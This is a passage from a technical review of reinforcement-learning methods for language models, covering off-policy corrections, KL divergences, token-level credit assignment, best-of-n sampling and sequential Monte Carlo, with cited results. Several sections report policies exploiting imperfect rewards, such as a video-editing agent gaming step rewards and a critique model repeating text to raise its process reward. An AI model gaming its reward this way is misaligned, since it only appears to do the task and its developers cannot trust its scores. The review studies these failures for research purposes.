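On four mathematics competitions, where the models could run code, CTPO averaged 51.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, CTPO averaged 58.8%, GSPO 55.5% and GRPO 54.6%, though GRPO was ahead on one competition and GSPO narrowly on another. These averages are weaker evidence for the cumulative ratio than they appear, because CTPO also lets its clipping limits widen along the output. With fixed limits, the larger model averaged 55.7%, about the same as with GSPO. The proof that CTPO is unbiased also assumes a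 separate advantage for each token, while the experiments used one reward for the whole output, which depends on later tokens that still come from the old policy.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The software that generates text and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) attribute most of the resulting instability to what they call drift.

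Suppose every output earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives two options probabilities of 0.5 each, but the sampler picks the first 60% of the time. The average update to the first option's logit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so that option becomes more likely even though it earns no more than the second. The developer then copies the new parameters to the sampler, which again picks the first option slightly more often than the trainer would, and the error builds up. Subtracting a group's mean reward does not fully solve this, because the expected advantage is still positive after a prefix that usually leads to success.

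Score centering subtracts the average gradient under the sampler, 0.1 in this example, at every prefix. In statistics, the gradient of a log-probability is called the score. Computing this average is practical because the model is locally normalized, so it takes one sum over the vocabulary. Averaging over whole outputs would take a sum over all possible outputs. Marek and Ryabinin approximate the average at each prefix using the sampler's 128 most probable tokens and an estimate for the rest.

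They trained models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. When the sampler used coarser number formats than the trainer, score centering matched or beat methods based on importance ratios, and its advantage grew as the formats got coarser. With mild rounding, the uncorrected policy gradient did as well as any correction over 800 steps. On theoretical grounds, Han and Hu consider score centering unnecessary with whole-output ratios and a group-mean baseline, but recommend it with clipped per-token ratios, where leaving it out generally biases the update. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating agents, already uses score centering for this purpose.

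Score centering can't correct for continuations written by the old policy. In the used-car example, an answer that opens with the March inspection goes on to mention June 10% of the time under the reference model and 86% of the time under the target. Old samples would therefore make this opening look much worse than it is under the target. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that score centering can fail when the policy moves far from the one that produced the samples, and that full products of per-token ratios give extreme gradients. It recommends adding a penalty for diverging from the sampling policy. Combined with capped per-token ratios, this penalty gave the best results on all six of the paper's agent tasks and scored 14.3% higher than score centering alone on AppWorld, a test of using apps.

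These methods differ in how they estimate an update from imperfect samples, but none of them changes how the model normalizes. When the sampler and the trainer assign the same probabilities, all the ratios equal 1.

### Two ways to miss the target

Maximizing the KL-regularized objective means minimizing KL(π, q), the reverse KL divergence from the target q. This divergence averages over the policy's own outputs, so it penalizes the policy for producing outputs that are rare under the target, but penalizes it less for never producing some good ones. The forward divergence, KL(q, π), averages over the target's outputs and heavily penalizes the policy for missing any of them. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target, but if the model cannot match it, minimizing them leads to different policies.

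In the museum and boat example, let β be 0.25, and suppose the model is too limited to condition its second choice on its first. The table shows the closest it can get to the target.

| Plan | Target | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum in the morning, boat in the afternoon | 49.1% | 95.8% | 25% |
| Boat in the morning, museum in the afternoon | 49.1% | 0.05% | 25% |
| Both in the morning | 0.9% | 2.1% | 25% |
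| Both in the afternoon | 0.9% | 2.1% | 25% |

With reverse KL, the model produces the same workable plan 95.8% of the time, and a solution that favors the other workable plan just as often fits equally well. With forward KL, the model produces both workable plans, but half of its plans combine choices that clash. Reverse KL is therefore better for a traveler who needs one plan, but worse for someone who wants several to choose from. Local normalization doesn't cause the mismatch with the target, because a locally normalized model that could condition on its own first choice would match the target under either divergence.

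The target itself can also strongly favor one good answer over another. If two good answers have rewards of 1 and 0.9, β is 0.01 and the reference model finds them equally likely, the target makes the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. If the reward only records pass or fail, the target multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities. Tan and Hong analyze an idealized kind of training in which the policy changes only in this way. If a real model's correct answers become less varied under such a reward, either the model fits the target imperfectly or the developer has dropped the KL penalty. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, so the objective doesn't preserve variety.

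### Aiming at forward KL

Minimizing forward KL would be ordinary next-token training if we had samples from the target. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, do it without them. Let P(y) be the target's unnormalized probability, which is easy to compute for a given output. Up to a constant factor, the update is

average of [P(y) / π(y)] × ∇ log π(y), over outputs drawn from π

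This distributional policy gradient has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, but weights each output by P(y)/π(y) instead of the reward. An output's weight falls as the policy makes it more likely, which keeps the policy from concentrating its probability on a few outputs. When the policy matches the target distribution, every output has the same weight and the average update is zero.

They tested the method on 30-bit strings that had to contain a particular pattern somewhere, which is a property of the whole string. An ordinary autoregressive network trained on 500 examples rarely produced the pattern. They combined this network with a few features of whole strings, including whether the pattern was present, to get a globally normalized target, and then trained a second autoregressive network to match it. On average over several set-ups, the second network produced the pattern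 about 280 times as often as the first, and its average loss on new strings was 24% lower. With 20,000 examples, the first network had already learned the pattern, and the method did not improve on it.

This is direct evidence that a locally normalized model can learn a globally normalized target, though on a very small problem. Training was unstable when the samples came from the changing policy, so they came instead from a fixed policy, which was replaced only when the new policy was better. The weights also include the probability of a whole output, so for long texts they could vary as much as full importance ratios.

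### Matching features of whole outputs

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) also aims at a whole distribution, but it learns from example texts instead of a reward function. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several continuations of a passage. A frozen copy of the original network processes the passage with each continuation, and its internal activations provide a list of numbers called features. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of real ones.

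The policy gradient can do this if each continuation receives the reward

2 × (its features · features of the real text) − 2 × (its features · average features of the other samples)

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other samples. Suppose half of the real continuations have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), but the model writes only the first kind. On average, the first kind then earns 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1, while the missing kind would earn 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. When the model writes both kinds equally often, both earn 0. The reward thus depends on what else the model writes, which no fixed score for a single output can express.

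Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with next-token training on the same examples and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded code for passing tests and translations for overlap with a reference (BLEU). The models had about a billion parameters. In the table, "best of 16" scores only the best of 16 samples for each problem. The loss is the average next-token loss on real solutions, and lower is better.

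| Training | Code, one sample (%) | Code, best of 16 (%) | Loss on code | BLEU, one sample | BLEU, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| Next-token training | 45.5 | 72.8 | 0.289 | 17.2 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 75.2 | 0.774 | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| EBFT | 51.0 | 77.1 | 0.207 | 19.4 | 28.3 |

On translation, reinforcement learning beat next-token training with one sample but fell behind with 16, even though BLEU was its training reward. This suggests that reinforcement learning reduced diversity, since extra samples help less when they are alike. On code, it still led next-token training with 16 samples, but by less than with one. EBFT matched reinforcement learning with one sample and beat it with 16. Reinforcement learning did better with one sample when it started after some next-token training, reaching 52.9% on code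 and 21.0 BLEU, but it remained behind EBFT with 16.

EBFT also reached a lower next-token loss than training that minimizes that loss directly. It used continuations of only 8 tokens during training, but the features of much longer outputs also matched those of real text better. Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and noted that each update is slower than in next-token training.

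EBFT can replace a reward only where good examples exist, because it trains the model to write like those examples. A comparison that only records which of two answers people preferred doesn't provide an example to match. To teach the model to disclose the failed inspection, EBFT would need honest answers for the model to imitate and features that differ between honest and misleading answers.

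## Can credit be assigned to individual tokens or steps?

Training can assign credit to individual tokens or steps to reduce the noise that comes from giving every token in an output the same reward. The right credit depends on how the model would continue the text, so estimating it well takes an accurate second network or many extra samples. Methods that need less computation divide the reward among tokens or steps using other rules, and some of these rules change which outputs the model learns to prefer.

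### What one token contributes

Let V(h) be the value of a prefix h, which is the average final reward if the current policy writes the rest. The credit of a token t is the change it makes to this average:

credit(h, t) = V(h followed by t) − V(h)

The value of a finished output is its reward, so the credits along an output add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt. In the used-car example, an answer earns 11 if it mentions the failed June inspection and 10 if it doesn't. Mentioning the inspection has a credit of 0.5, and omitting it has a credit of −0.5. The choice between "the car" and "this car" has a credit of 0, so even 1,000 such choices would add no noise to the update.

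Credit is harder to interpret when parts of a text conflict. Suppose a model writes short stories that earn 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they contradict themselves. Half of the stories open with a sentence calling Anna an only child, and 10% of those later include a sentence about her brother. Either sentence would be fine without the other, and no other stories contradict themselves. The value is 0.95 before the opening, 0.9 after it, and 0 once the brother appears, so the opening sentence gets a credit of −0.05 and the sentence about the brother gets −0.9. If the sentences came in the opposite order, with the same probabilities, the "only child" sentence would get the −0.9.

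The credit also depends on what the model would have written next. If 60% of the stories with this opening mentioned a brother, the opening's credit would be −0.3 and the brother's −0.4, although the text is the same. If the model mentioned him in 10% of these stories but explained him away in half of those, his credit would be −0.45 instead of −0.9. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) makes the general point that a different continuation policy, or a different alternative to compare the token with, defines a different quantity.

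The survey also gives examples of how many tokens a single reward can cover. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems. In one software engineering test, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one wrong tool call on its third turn, a whole-output reward penalizes dozens of correct actions as much as the wrong one.

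### Predicting the values

PPO's value model learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. All prefixes of one output have the same training target, which is the reward that the output received. Over many outputs, however, the best prediction for a prefix is its value, the expected final reward when the policy completes that prefix.

PPO's λ setting determines how it uses the predictions. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value of the prefix before it. At λ = 0, the advantage is the predicted change in value, which is the estimated credit. Lower settings remove more noise but rely more on the predictions. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that at λ = 1 a bad value model can make the updates noisier but can't bias them, because the prediction is only a baseline. At lower settings, the value model's errors generally bias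 the updates.

The value model takes a lot of memory and is poor at comparing steps. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report that it needs 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. When they sampled five possible next steps in a mathematical solution, the value model picked the best one at close to chance level for most of training.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they tested whether PPO's value model correctly predicted if the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a solution. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they tested and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the value model predicted a rise of 0.036.

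The TPPO method uses a value model that represents each token's change in value directly. By Bayes' rule, a token that is four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones multiplies the odds of success by four, so a 50% chance becomes 80%. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions, so the model outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability.

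TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. But when Wang and colleagues trained both value models on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's value model predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for the standard one. Many steps hardly affect success, so some of these directions are noise, but excluding the noisiest cases raised TPPO's figure only to 53.94%. TPPO's overall value estimates were clearly more accurate than PPO's, which may explain more of the improvement than its judgment of single steps.

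Some values are hard to predict because they require lookahead. To judge a half-filled Sudoku, a value model has to determine whether the grid can still be completed, which takes most of the work of solving it. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this by giving the value model, but not the policy, the solution. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token being judged, which permits a reference answer but rules out feedback on the finished output.

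The tests used 4-billion-parameter models and λ = 1. An ordinary value model did worse than GRPO's group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on predicting what programs do, but better on a mixture of short puzzles. A value model given the extra information beat both on all three tasks. On the program task, the extra information was only the other answers in the group and their rewards, so the method doesn't always need a known solution.

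### Sampling the continuations

A developer can also estimate the value of a prefix directly by having the model complete it several times and averaging the rewards. VinePPO does this after each reasoning step, usually with nine continuations, and gives all the tokens in a step the same credit. The estimates are unbiased but noisy. If the chance of success is 50%, nine continuations give a standard error of 0.17 for one value and 0.24 for the difference between two. These errors average out over many outputs.

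Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on mathematics problems, changing only how they estimated the values. VinePPO's extra sampling made each iteration take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.51 for the larger model and 3.0 for the smaller. VinePPO's value estimates became more accurate towards the end of a solution, where less remained undecided, while PPO's value model became less accurate. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

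*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea from reasoning steps to segments of text. In one version, the continuations form a tree, which lets the method directly compare segments that branch from the same prefix. The paper argues that sampling suits language models better than a value model does, because training often uses only a few outputs per prompt (eight, for example), which gives a value model little to learn from.

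Sampling requires us to return to the prefix. With plain text, we only have to feed it back to the model, but an agent may have sent an email or changed a database. Zhang proves that records of past runs can't always replace such a restart. Suppose an agent chooses between two payment buttons according to a detail of the page that its log doesn't record, and every payment succeeds. The log is consistent with a world where the left button always works and the right one would have failed on half of the pages, but it is equally consistent with the reverse. No method that uses only the log can determine which button deserves more credit.

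### Judging each step

A process reward model estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common formula, in which a step's reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. The method assumes that each step of a good output looks good when the model scores it. A process reward model can locate an error, but, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, its training data needs a correctness label for every step, while an outcome reward model needs only one per solution.

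Judging whether each sentence is correct does not assign credit. Every sentence of the used-car answer that omits the failed June inspection is true, so a judge of correctness would approve them all. To catch the omission, the judge would have to estimate whether the rest of the answer will mention the inspection, which is a value estimate.

Adding up step rewards can also change the preferred length. With the logarithmic formula, a step that is 90% likely to be correct earns −0.105, so ten such steps earn −1.05 and twenty earn −2.1, which favours short solutions. If the reward is the probability itself, ten steps earn 9 and twenty earn 18, which favours long ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure in a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process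 reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that edits videos. With step rewards at a fixed weight, 44.1% of the agent's attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% when GRPO used only the final reward. Scores also fell on every type of task but one. Gradually reducing the weight of the step rewards during training fixed most of this. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 with the final reward alone. On the remaining type, Fine Cut, the score improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with the final reward alone. So the step rewards helped early in training but did harm when the model kept optimizing them.

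### Dividing up a final reward

Developers who already have a reward model for whole answers can try to extract token rewards from it. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs the reward model on every prefix and rewards each token by how much it changes the score. These changes add up to the score of the whole answer minus the score of the prompt alone. In the paper's example, a model answers "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse", and most of the reward goes to "Yes". RED needs no new training or labels and very little extra computation, but it assumes that a reward model trained on complete answers gives useful scores to unfinished ones.

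With RED added to PPO, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the starting model in 59.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 33.5% with PPO alone, and lost 20.5%, down from 31.5%. The benefit is doubtful for two newer models. For LLaMA3, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 31.5%. For Qwen2.5, losses rose slightly more than wins.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that credit can be assigned too finely. People usually judge whether a claim is right or a tone is suitable at the level of a sentence, and dividing a noisy score among single tokens can amplify its errors. The method replaces each sentence with variants and measures how the score of the whole answer changes. It then uses these changes in a bargaining formula that divides the reward among the sentences so that no single one receives nearly all of it. A small network divides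 each sentence's share among its tokens. Most of the extra computation comes from creating and scoring the variants.

In tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred S2T-RLHF to an earlier token-level method in 51.5% of comparisons and preferred the earlier method in 38.0%. Against training with an undivided reward, S2T-RLHF won 53.0% of comparisons, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. Compared with dividing the reward only among sentences, dividing it only among tokens was less stable early in training, especially with large learning rates, but ended with a higher reward.

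*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DATC, a method that estimates whether making a sampled token more likely would raise the reward model's score. It uses the reward model's gradient, which measures how the score would respond to small changes in each token's input. DATC gives more weight to tokens estimated to raise the score if the answer scored above its group's average, and to tokens estimated to lower it if the answer scored below, so that training suppresses those tokens more. The weights in each answer average 1, and no token's weight exceeds 4 in the main experiments. The method assumes that the gradient at the existing text predicts the effect of a different word, and it requires the reward model to use the same tokens as the policy. DATC adds 5.7 to 9.1% to GPU time.

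Hu and colleagues compared several methods, starting each from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates, in percent, against reference answers on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

| Method | Wins (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0 |
| GRPO, same weight for every token | 37.4 |
| RED | 13.2 |
| DATC | 49.6 |
| DATC with its weights shuffled among the tokens | 32.6 |

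The shuffled version did worse than GRPO, so uneven weights help only if they fall on the right tokens. The benefit also depends on the starting model. When training started from an instruction-tuned version, DATC's win rate was 73.7% and GRPO's was 72.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between DATC's training runs.

### Which methods change the preference?

Exact credit is a case of potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So are the differences RED uses as token rewards, where the potential is the reward model's score for each prefix. The optimal policy stays the same even if these prefix scores are inaccurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards while keeping each answer's total the same, and RED still did better than PPO with a single final reward.

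The guarantee requires training to credit each token with all the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to the unfinished answer "The car passed its safety inspection in March" and 0.3 to an opening about the June failure, while the complete answers score 0 and 1. The text after the March opening earns −0.8 and the text after the June opening earns 0.7, so each answer's rewards add up to its final score. But if training credited each opening only with its own reward, it would favour the misleading March opening. Low settings of λ move towards this kind of update and rely on the value model to estimate the later rewards. Hu and colleagues tested RED with GRPO, which has no value model, so RED's poor result there may partly reflect how the algorithm used the token rewards.

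A token's share of the reward must also not depend on later text. Suppose two answers start with the same sentence and both earn 1, but a rule based on the whole answer gives that sentence 0.8 in one answer and 0.2 in the other. The second sentences then get 0.2 and 0.8. Crediting each token with the rewards from that point on would favour the answer whose second sentence got 0.8, although both answers are equally good.

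Uneven weights can have a similar effect. Suppose a token appears equally often in answers with an advantage of 1 and answers with an advantage of −1, so its average advantage is 0. If its weight is 2 in the good answers and 0.5 in the bad ones, its average update is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the model learns to use it more for no gain in reward. DATC can do this to any token that the gradient favours. Hu and colleagues prove that their weights increase the predicted gain from one small step, under a linear approximation of the reward model, but this doesn't guarantee that the optimum stays the same. In practice, S2T-RLHF also multiplies a whole answer's advantage by token weights, so keeping the total reward the same doesn't prevent the problem there either.

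*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) weights segments by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. Accuracy on one competition was 8.33%, compared with 4.58% for GRPO. However, the model also wrote longer answers, and Lai-Dang and Shin caution that their diagnostics don't prove that the segments caused the gains. Uncertainty shows where the model had a real choice, but it doesn't measure whether that choice affected the reward.

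| Method | Main extra cost | Effect on the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values, λ = 1 | A second network | None |
| Learned values, λ below 1 | A second network | None if the values are exact |
| Sampled continuations | Much more text to generate | None |
| Step judgments added to the final reward | Labels for every step | Usually changes it |
| Differences between prefix scores (RED) | Scoring every prefix | None if each token is credited with all later rewards |
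| Token weights that depend on the answer's reward (DATC) | A gradient from the reward model | Can change it |

### Dense credit or a single reward?

The main argument for a single final reward is that it gives the policy less to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat when a trustworthy program checks the answer, while process reward models are learned and can be biased. This advantage is smaller for honesty or style, where the final reward also comes from a learned model. But each additional judgment can still add errors, and the video-editing agent shows how far a policy can exploit them.

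Dense credit, meaning a separate signal for each token or step, reduces noise only if it is accurate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO without any token credit slightly outperformed PPO with an ordinary value model, at 35.4% to 34.6% for the smaller model and 38.5% to 37.5% for the larger. TPPO beat both by several points. RED and DATC also scored on either side of GRPO. Together, these comparisons suggest that inaccurate token credit can be worse than none, although each comes from the paper that proposed the winning method.

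Using the dense signal only as a baseline avoids much of the conflict, since the final reward remains the only goal. A value model does this at λ = 1, even when it can see the solution. Some noise remains, because a token's advantage still includes chance variation in everything written after it. Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ very slightly, to 0.999888, clearly improved results on their short puzzles despite the possible bias. At that setting, about 40% of the final reward's signal still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token output. At 0.95, which earlier comparisons often used, almost none of it would remain after a few hundred tokens. Those comparisons may therefore have understated how well value models work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) considers it an open question whether methods that rely more on predicted values can outperform those that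 use complete outcomes.

Dense credit should help most on long tasks, but much of the evidence comes from shorter ones. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematical solutions of at most 8,192 tokens, and Venkatraman and colleagues allowed about 32,000 on their longest task. Agents that use 131,000 tokens per task have more to gain from knowing which action caused a failure. But their environments are harder to restart, so that credit is harder to measure by sampling.

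## What does scoring whole outputs during generation add?

A developer can score whole outputs during generation without changing the model's parameters. With an accurate score and enough samples, several methods can get arbitrarily close to the target distribution, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted by exponentiated reward. All of them need extra computation for every answer. The shortcut that needs the least computation, checking the text one token at a time, produces a different distribution.

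### Filtering one token at a time

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Locally constrained decoding enforces the format at every step by removing each token that would make a valid output impossible, then renormalizing the probabilities of the remaining tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-bit example to show how this distorts the model's distribution.

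Suppose a model writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and an output is valid if it contains exactly one 1. The valid outputs, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely under the model, so each should get a probability of 1/3 once invalid outputs are excluded. But the filter allows either bit at the first step, so half of its outputs start with 1 and must become 100. The other half splits evenly between 001 and 010, which get 1/4 each. The bias grows with length. With 20 bits, the valid string that starts with 1 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/20.

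We can correct this by weighting each prefix by the probability that the unfiltered model would complete it validly. After 0, two of the four possible endings are valid, so the weight is 1/2. After 1, only the ending 00 is valid, so the weight is 1/4. The first bit should therefore be 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The prefixes 00 and 01 both have a weight of 1/2, so the second bit splits the 2/3 equally, and each valid string gets 1/3. These weights are the exponentiated soft values when the reward is zero for valid strings and minus infinity for the rest. The filter treats every positive weight as 1. The corrected sampler still normalizes at every step, so the bias came from the filter's lack of lookahead.

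Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies such weights to a group of partial outputs, called particles. It extends each particle by one token, then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. With 600 particles from the unfiltered model, about 300 start with 0 and 300 with 1. Resampling changes this to about 400 starting with 0 and 200 with 1. After the next bit, there are about 200 each of 00 and 01, and 100 each of 10 and 11. Each particle's new weight is its prefix's value divided by the value of the prefix without the last bit: 1 for 00 and 01, 2 for 10 and 0 for 11. Resampling now leaves about 200 each of 00, 01 and 10, which are the correct proportions.

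For real text, Dang and colleagues have to estimate the weights. They describe the required format with a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. They also train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, because a hidden Markov model's probabilities are easy to sum over all possible continuations. Their method, P-GCD, combines the two to estimate how likely a valid completion is after each possible next token. A version that needs less computation, GCD, only checks whether some valid completion fits within the length limit. Ordinary filtering doesn't check this, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit.

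When Llama 3.1 8B wrote function calls in JSON, filtering got 69.7% right with 16 particles and P-GCD got 71.6%. P-GCD reached 70.5% with only four particles. On database queries, P-GCD scored 56.2% with one particle, below filtering's 59.8%, but with eight it scored 69.1%, above filtering's 67.2%. Most of the improvement on queries came from using more particles, which helped filtering too. Filtering took 1.08 times as long as unconstrained generation, and P-GCD took 3 to 10 times as long.

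This approach relies on a format that an automaton can check. Nobody has an automaton that checks for honesty or politeness, so developers usually have only a neural network that scores text for such qualities.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of judging unfinished text. The model generates n complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

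If the reward only records pass or fail, best-of-n matches the KL-regularized optimum exactly for some value of β. Both methods raise the total probability of the passing outputs and leave their relative probabilities unchanged. In the used-car example, 72% of the reference model's answers hide the failed June inspection. The best of four answers hides it only if all four do, and the probability of that is 0.72⁴, or 27%. The optimum with β = 0.51 has the same rate. With β = 0.25, the rate falls to 4.5%, which is about the rate for the best of nine or ten answers.

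With graded rewards, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Let F(y) be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than y. If no single output is very likely, then

probability of y under best-of-n ≈ p_ref(y) × n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

This approximation follows from the exact formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The approximation has the form of the KL-regularized optimum, with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). So best-of-n approximates a globally normalized distribution for a transformed reward. In the two-token example, the target probabilities of aa, bb, ba and ab are 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08, and the best of two samples gives 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06.

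Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 samples. The divergence can be smaller than this bound, which earlier papers had treated as an exact value. With two equally likely outputs, for example, it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. They also prove that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 samples. In several experiments they cite, best-of-n gains at least as much reward for a given divergence as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

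The drawback of best-of-n is that it can need many samples. It can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, so if the reference model meets a condition once in a million attempts, the best of 1,000 answers meets it about once in a thousand. Choosing among short blocks of text as the model writes takes far fewer samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that picks a candidate at random, favoring high rewards, and proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with block length. But shorter blocks require more frequent scoring, and the score of an unfinished text has to reflect how it could end.

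### When the scorer is wrong

Taking more samples also gives the reward model more chances to score one wrongly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. The top-scoring answer is worthless 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000, and nearly always with 5,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound that captures both effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough, the true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's by at most about

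C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

up to constant factors. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs. C measures coverage, meaning how well the reference model already covers the good policy's outputs, and is larger when those outputs are rarer. The first term shrinks with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because the selected answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. In the example above, ε is only 0.03, but the second term reaches 1 at 1,000 samples.

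Huang and colleagues propose another rule, called inference-time pessimism. It rejects candidates that score below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A candidate's weight therefore grows linearly with its score above the threshold, while in the KL-regularized target it grows exponentially. They prove that this rule achieves the best possible guarantee for a given ε and C, up to a constant, and that the guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, while their method kept its gains. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that the soft variant of best-of-n can also do better than the ordinary one when the reward model is unreliable.

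These errors aren't specific to selection. A policy trained on the same reward model can learn to exploit the same mistakes.

### A learned correction to the model

The whole-output score doesn't have to come from human preferences. It can also measure how the model's text differs from human text. A residual energy-based model multiplies a locally normalized model's probability by a learned correction:

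p(y) = p_LM(y) × exp(−E(y)) / Z

In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) learn the energy E by training a classifier to predict whether the 40 tokens after a 120-token opening came from a person or from the language model. If the classifier gives 3-to-1 odds that a person wrote a continuation, exp(−E) is 3. With a perfect classifier, the corrected model matches human text exactly and Z is 1. To generate text, they draw several continuations from the language model and pick one with probability proportional to exp(−E). This is the soft variant of best-of-n, with −E as the reward.

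The corrected model had lower perplexity than the locally normalized baselines on both a book collection and a news collection, and human judges significantly preferred its text. One baseline was an autoregressive model with as many parameters as the language model and classifier combined, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the classifier learned from examples of the model's own mistakes, while the baselines had ordinary next-token training. Some versions of the classifier also processed the text in both directions, and some used outside training data.

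If the language model already matched human text, no classifier could tell the two apart better than chance, and there would be nothing to correct. The gain therefore measures what next-token training missed. Deng and colleagues also derive the corrected model's next-token probabilities, which follow the soft-value formula with −E as the reward, so a locally normalized model could represent the improved distribution. They use these probabilities only for analysis, because estimating the soft values at every step takes too many samples.

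### Steering unfinished text

Resampling only finished texts wastes computation on continuations that went wrong early. Twisted SMC instead resamples unfinished texts, using a network trained to estimate the exponentiated soft value of each prefix. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call these estimates twists in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The last weight always uses the true score of the finished text, so even with inaccurate twists the method approaches the target as the number of particles grows, though it needs more particles to get close.

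The twists can also change the next-token probabilities directly. We multiply the model's probability for each token by the twist of the resulting prefix, then renormalize over the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues tested both uses on a small model that writes children's stories, searching for rare toxic ones, which is useful for safety testing. Random sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce a story that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Resampling with twists came close to the target distribution, and changing the next-token probabilities did so with far fewer particles. Adding resampling to the changed probabilities brought no further benefit.

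They then compared single samples from the twisted model with samples from policies trained with PPO, which minimizes reverse KL, and the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes forward KL. The table gives both divergences from the target, and lower is better. In the infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens leading up to a given ending.

| Task | Divergence | Twisted model | DPG | PPO |
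|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | Reverse | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
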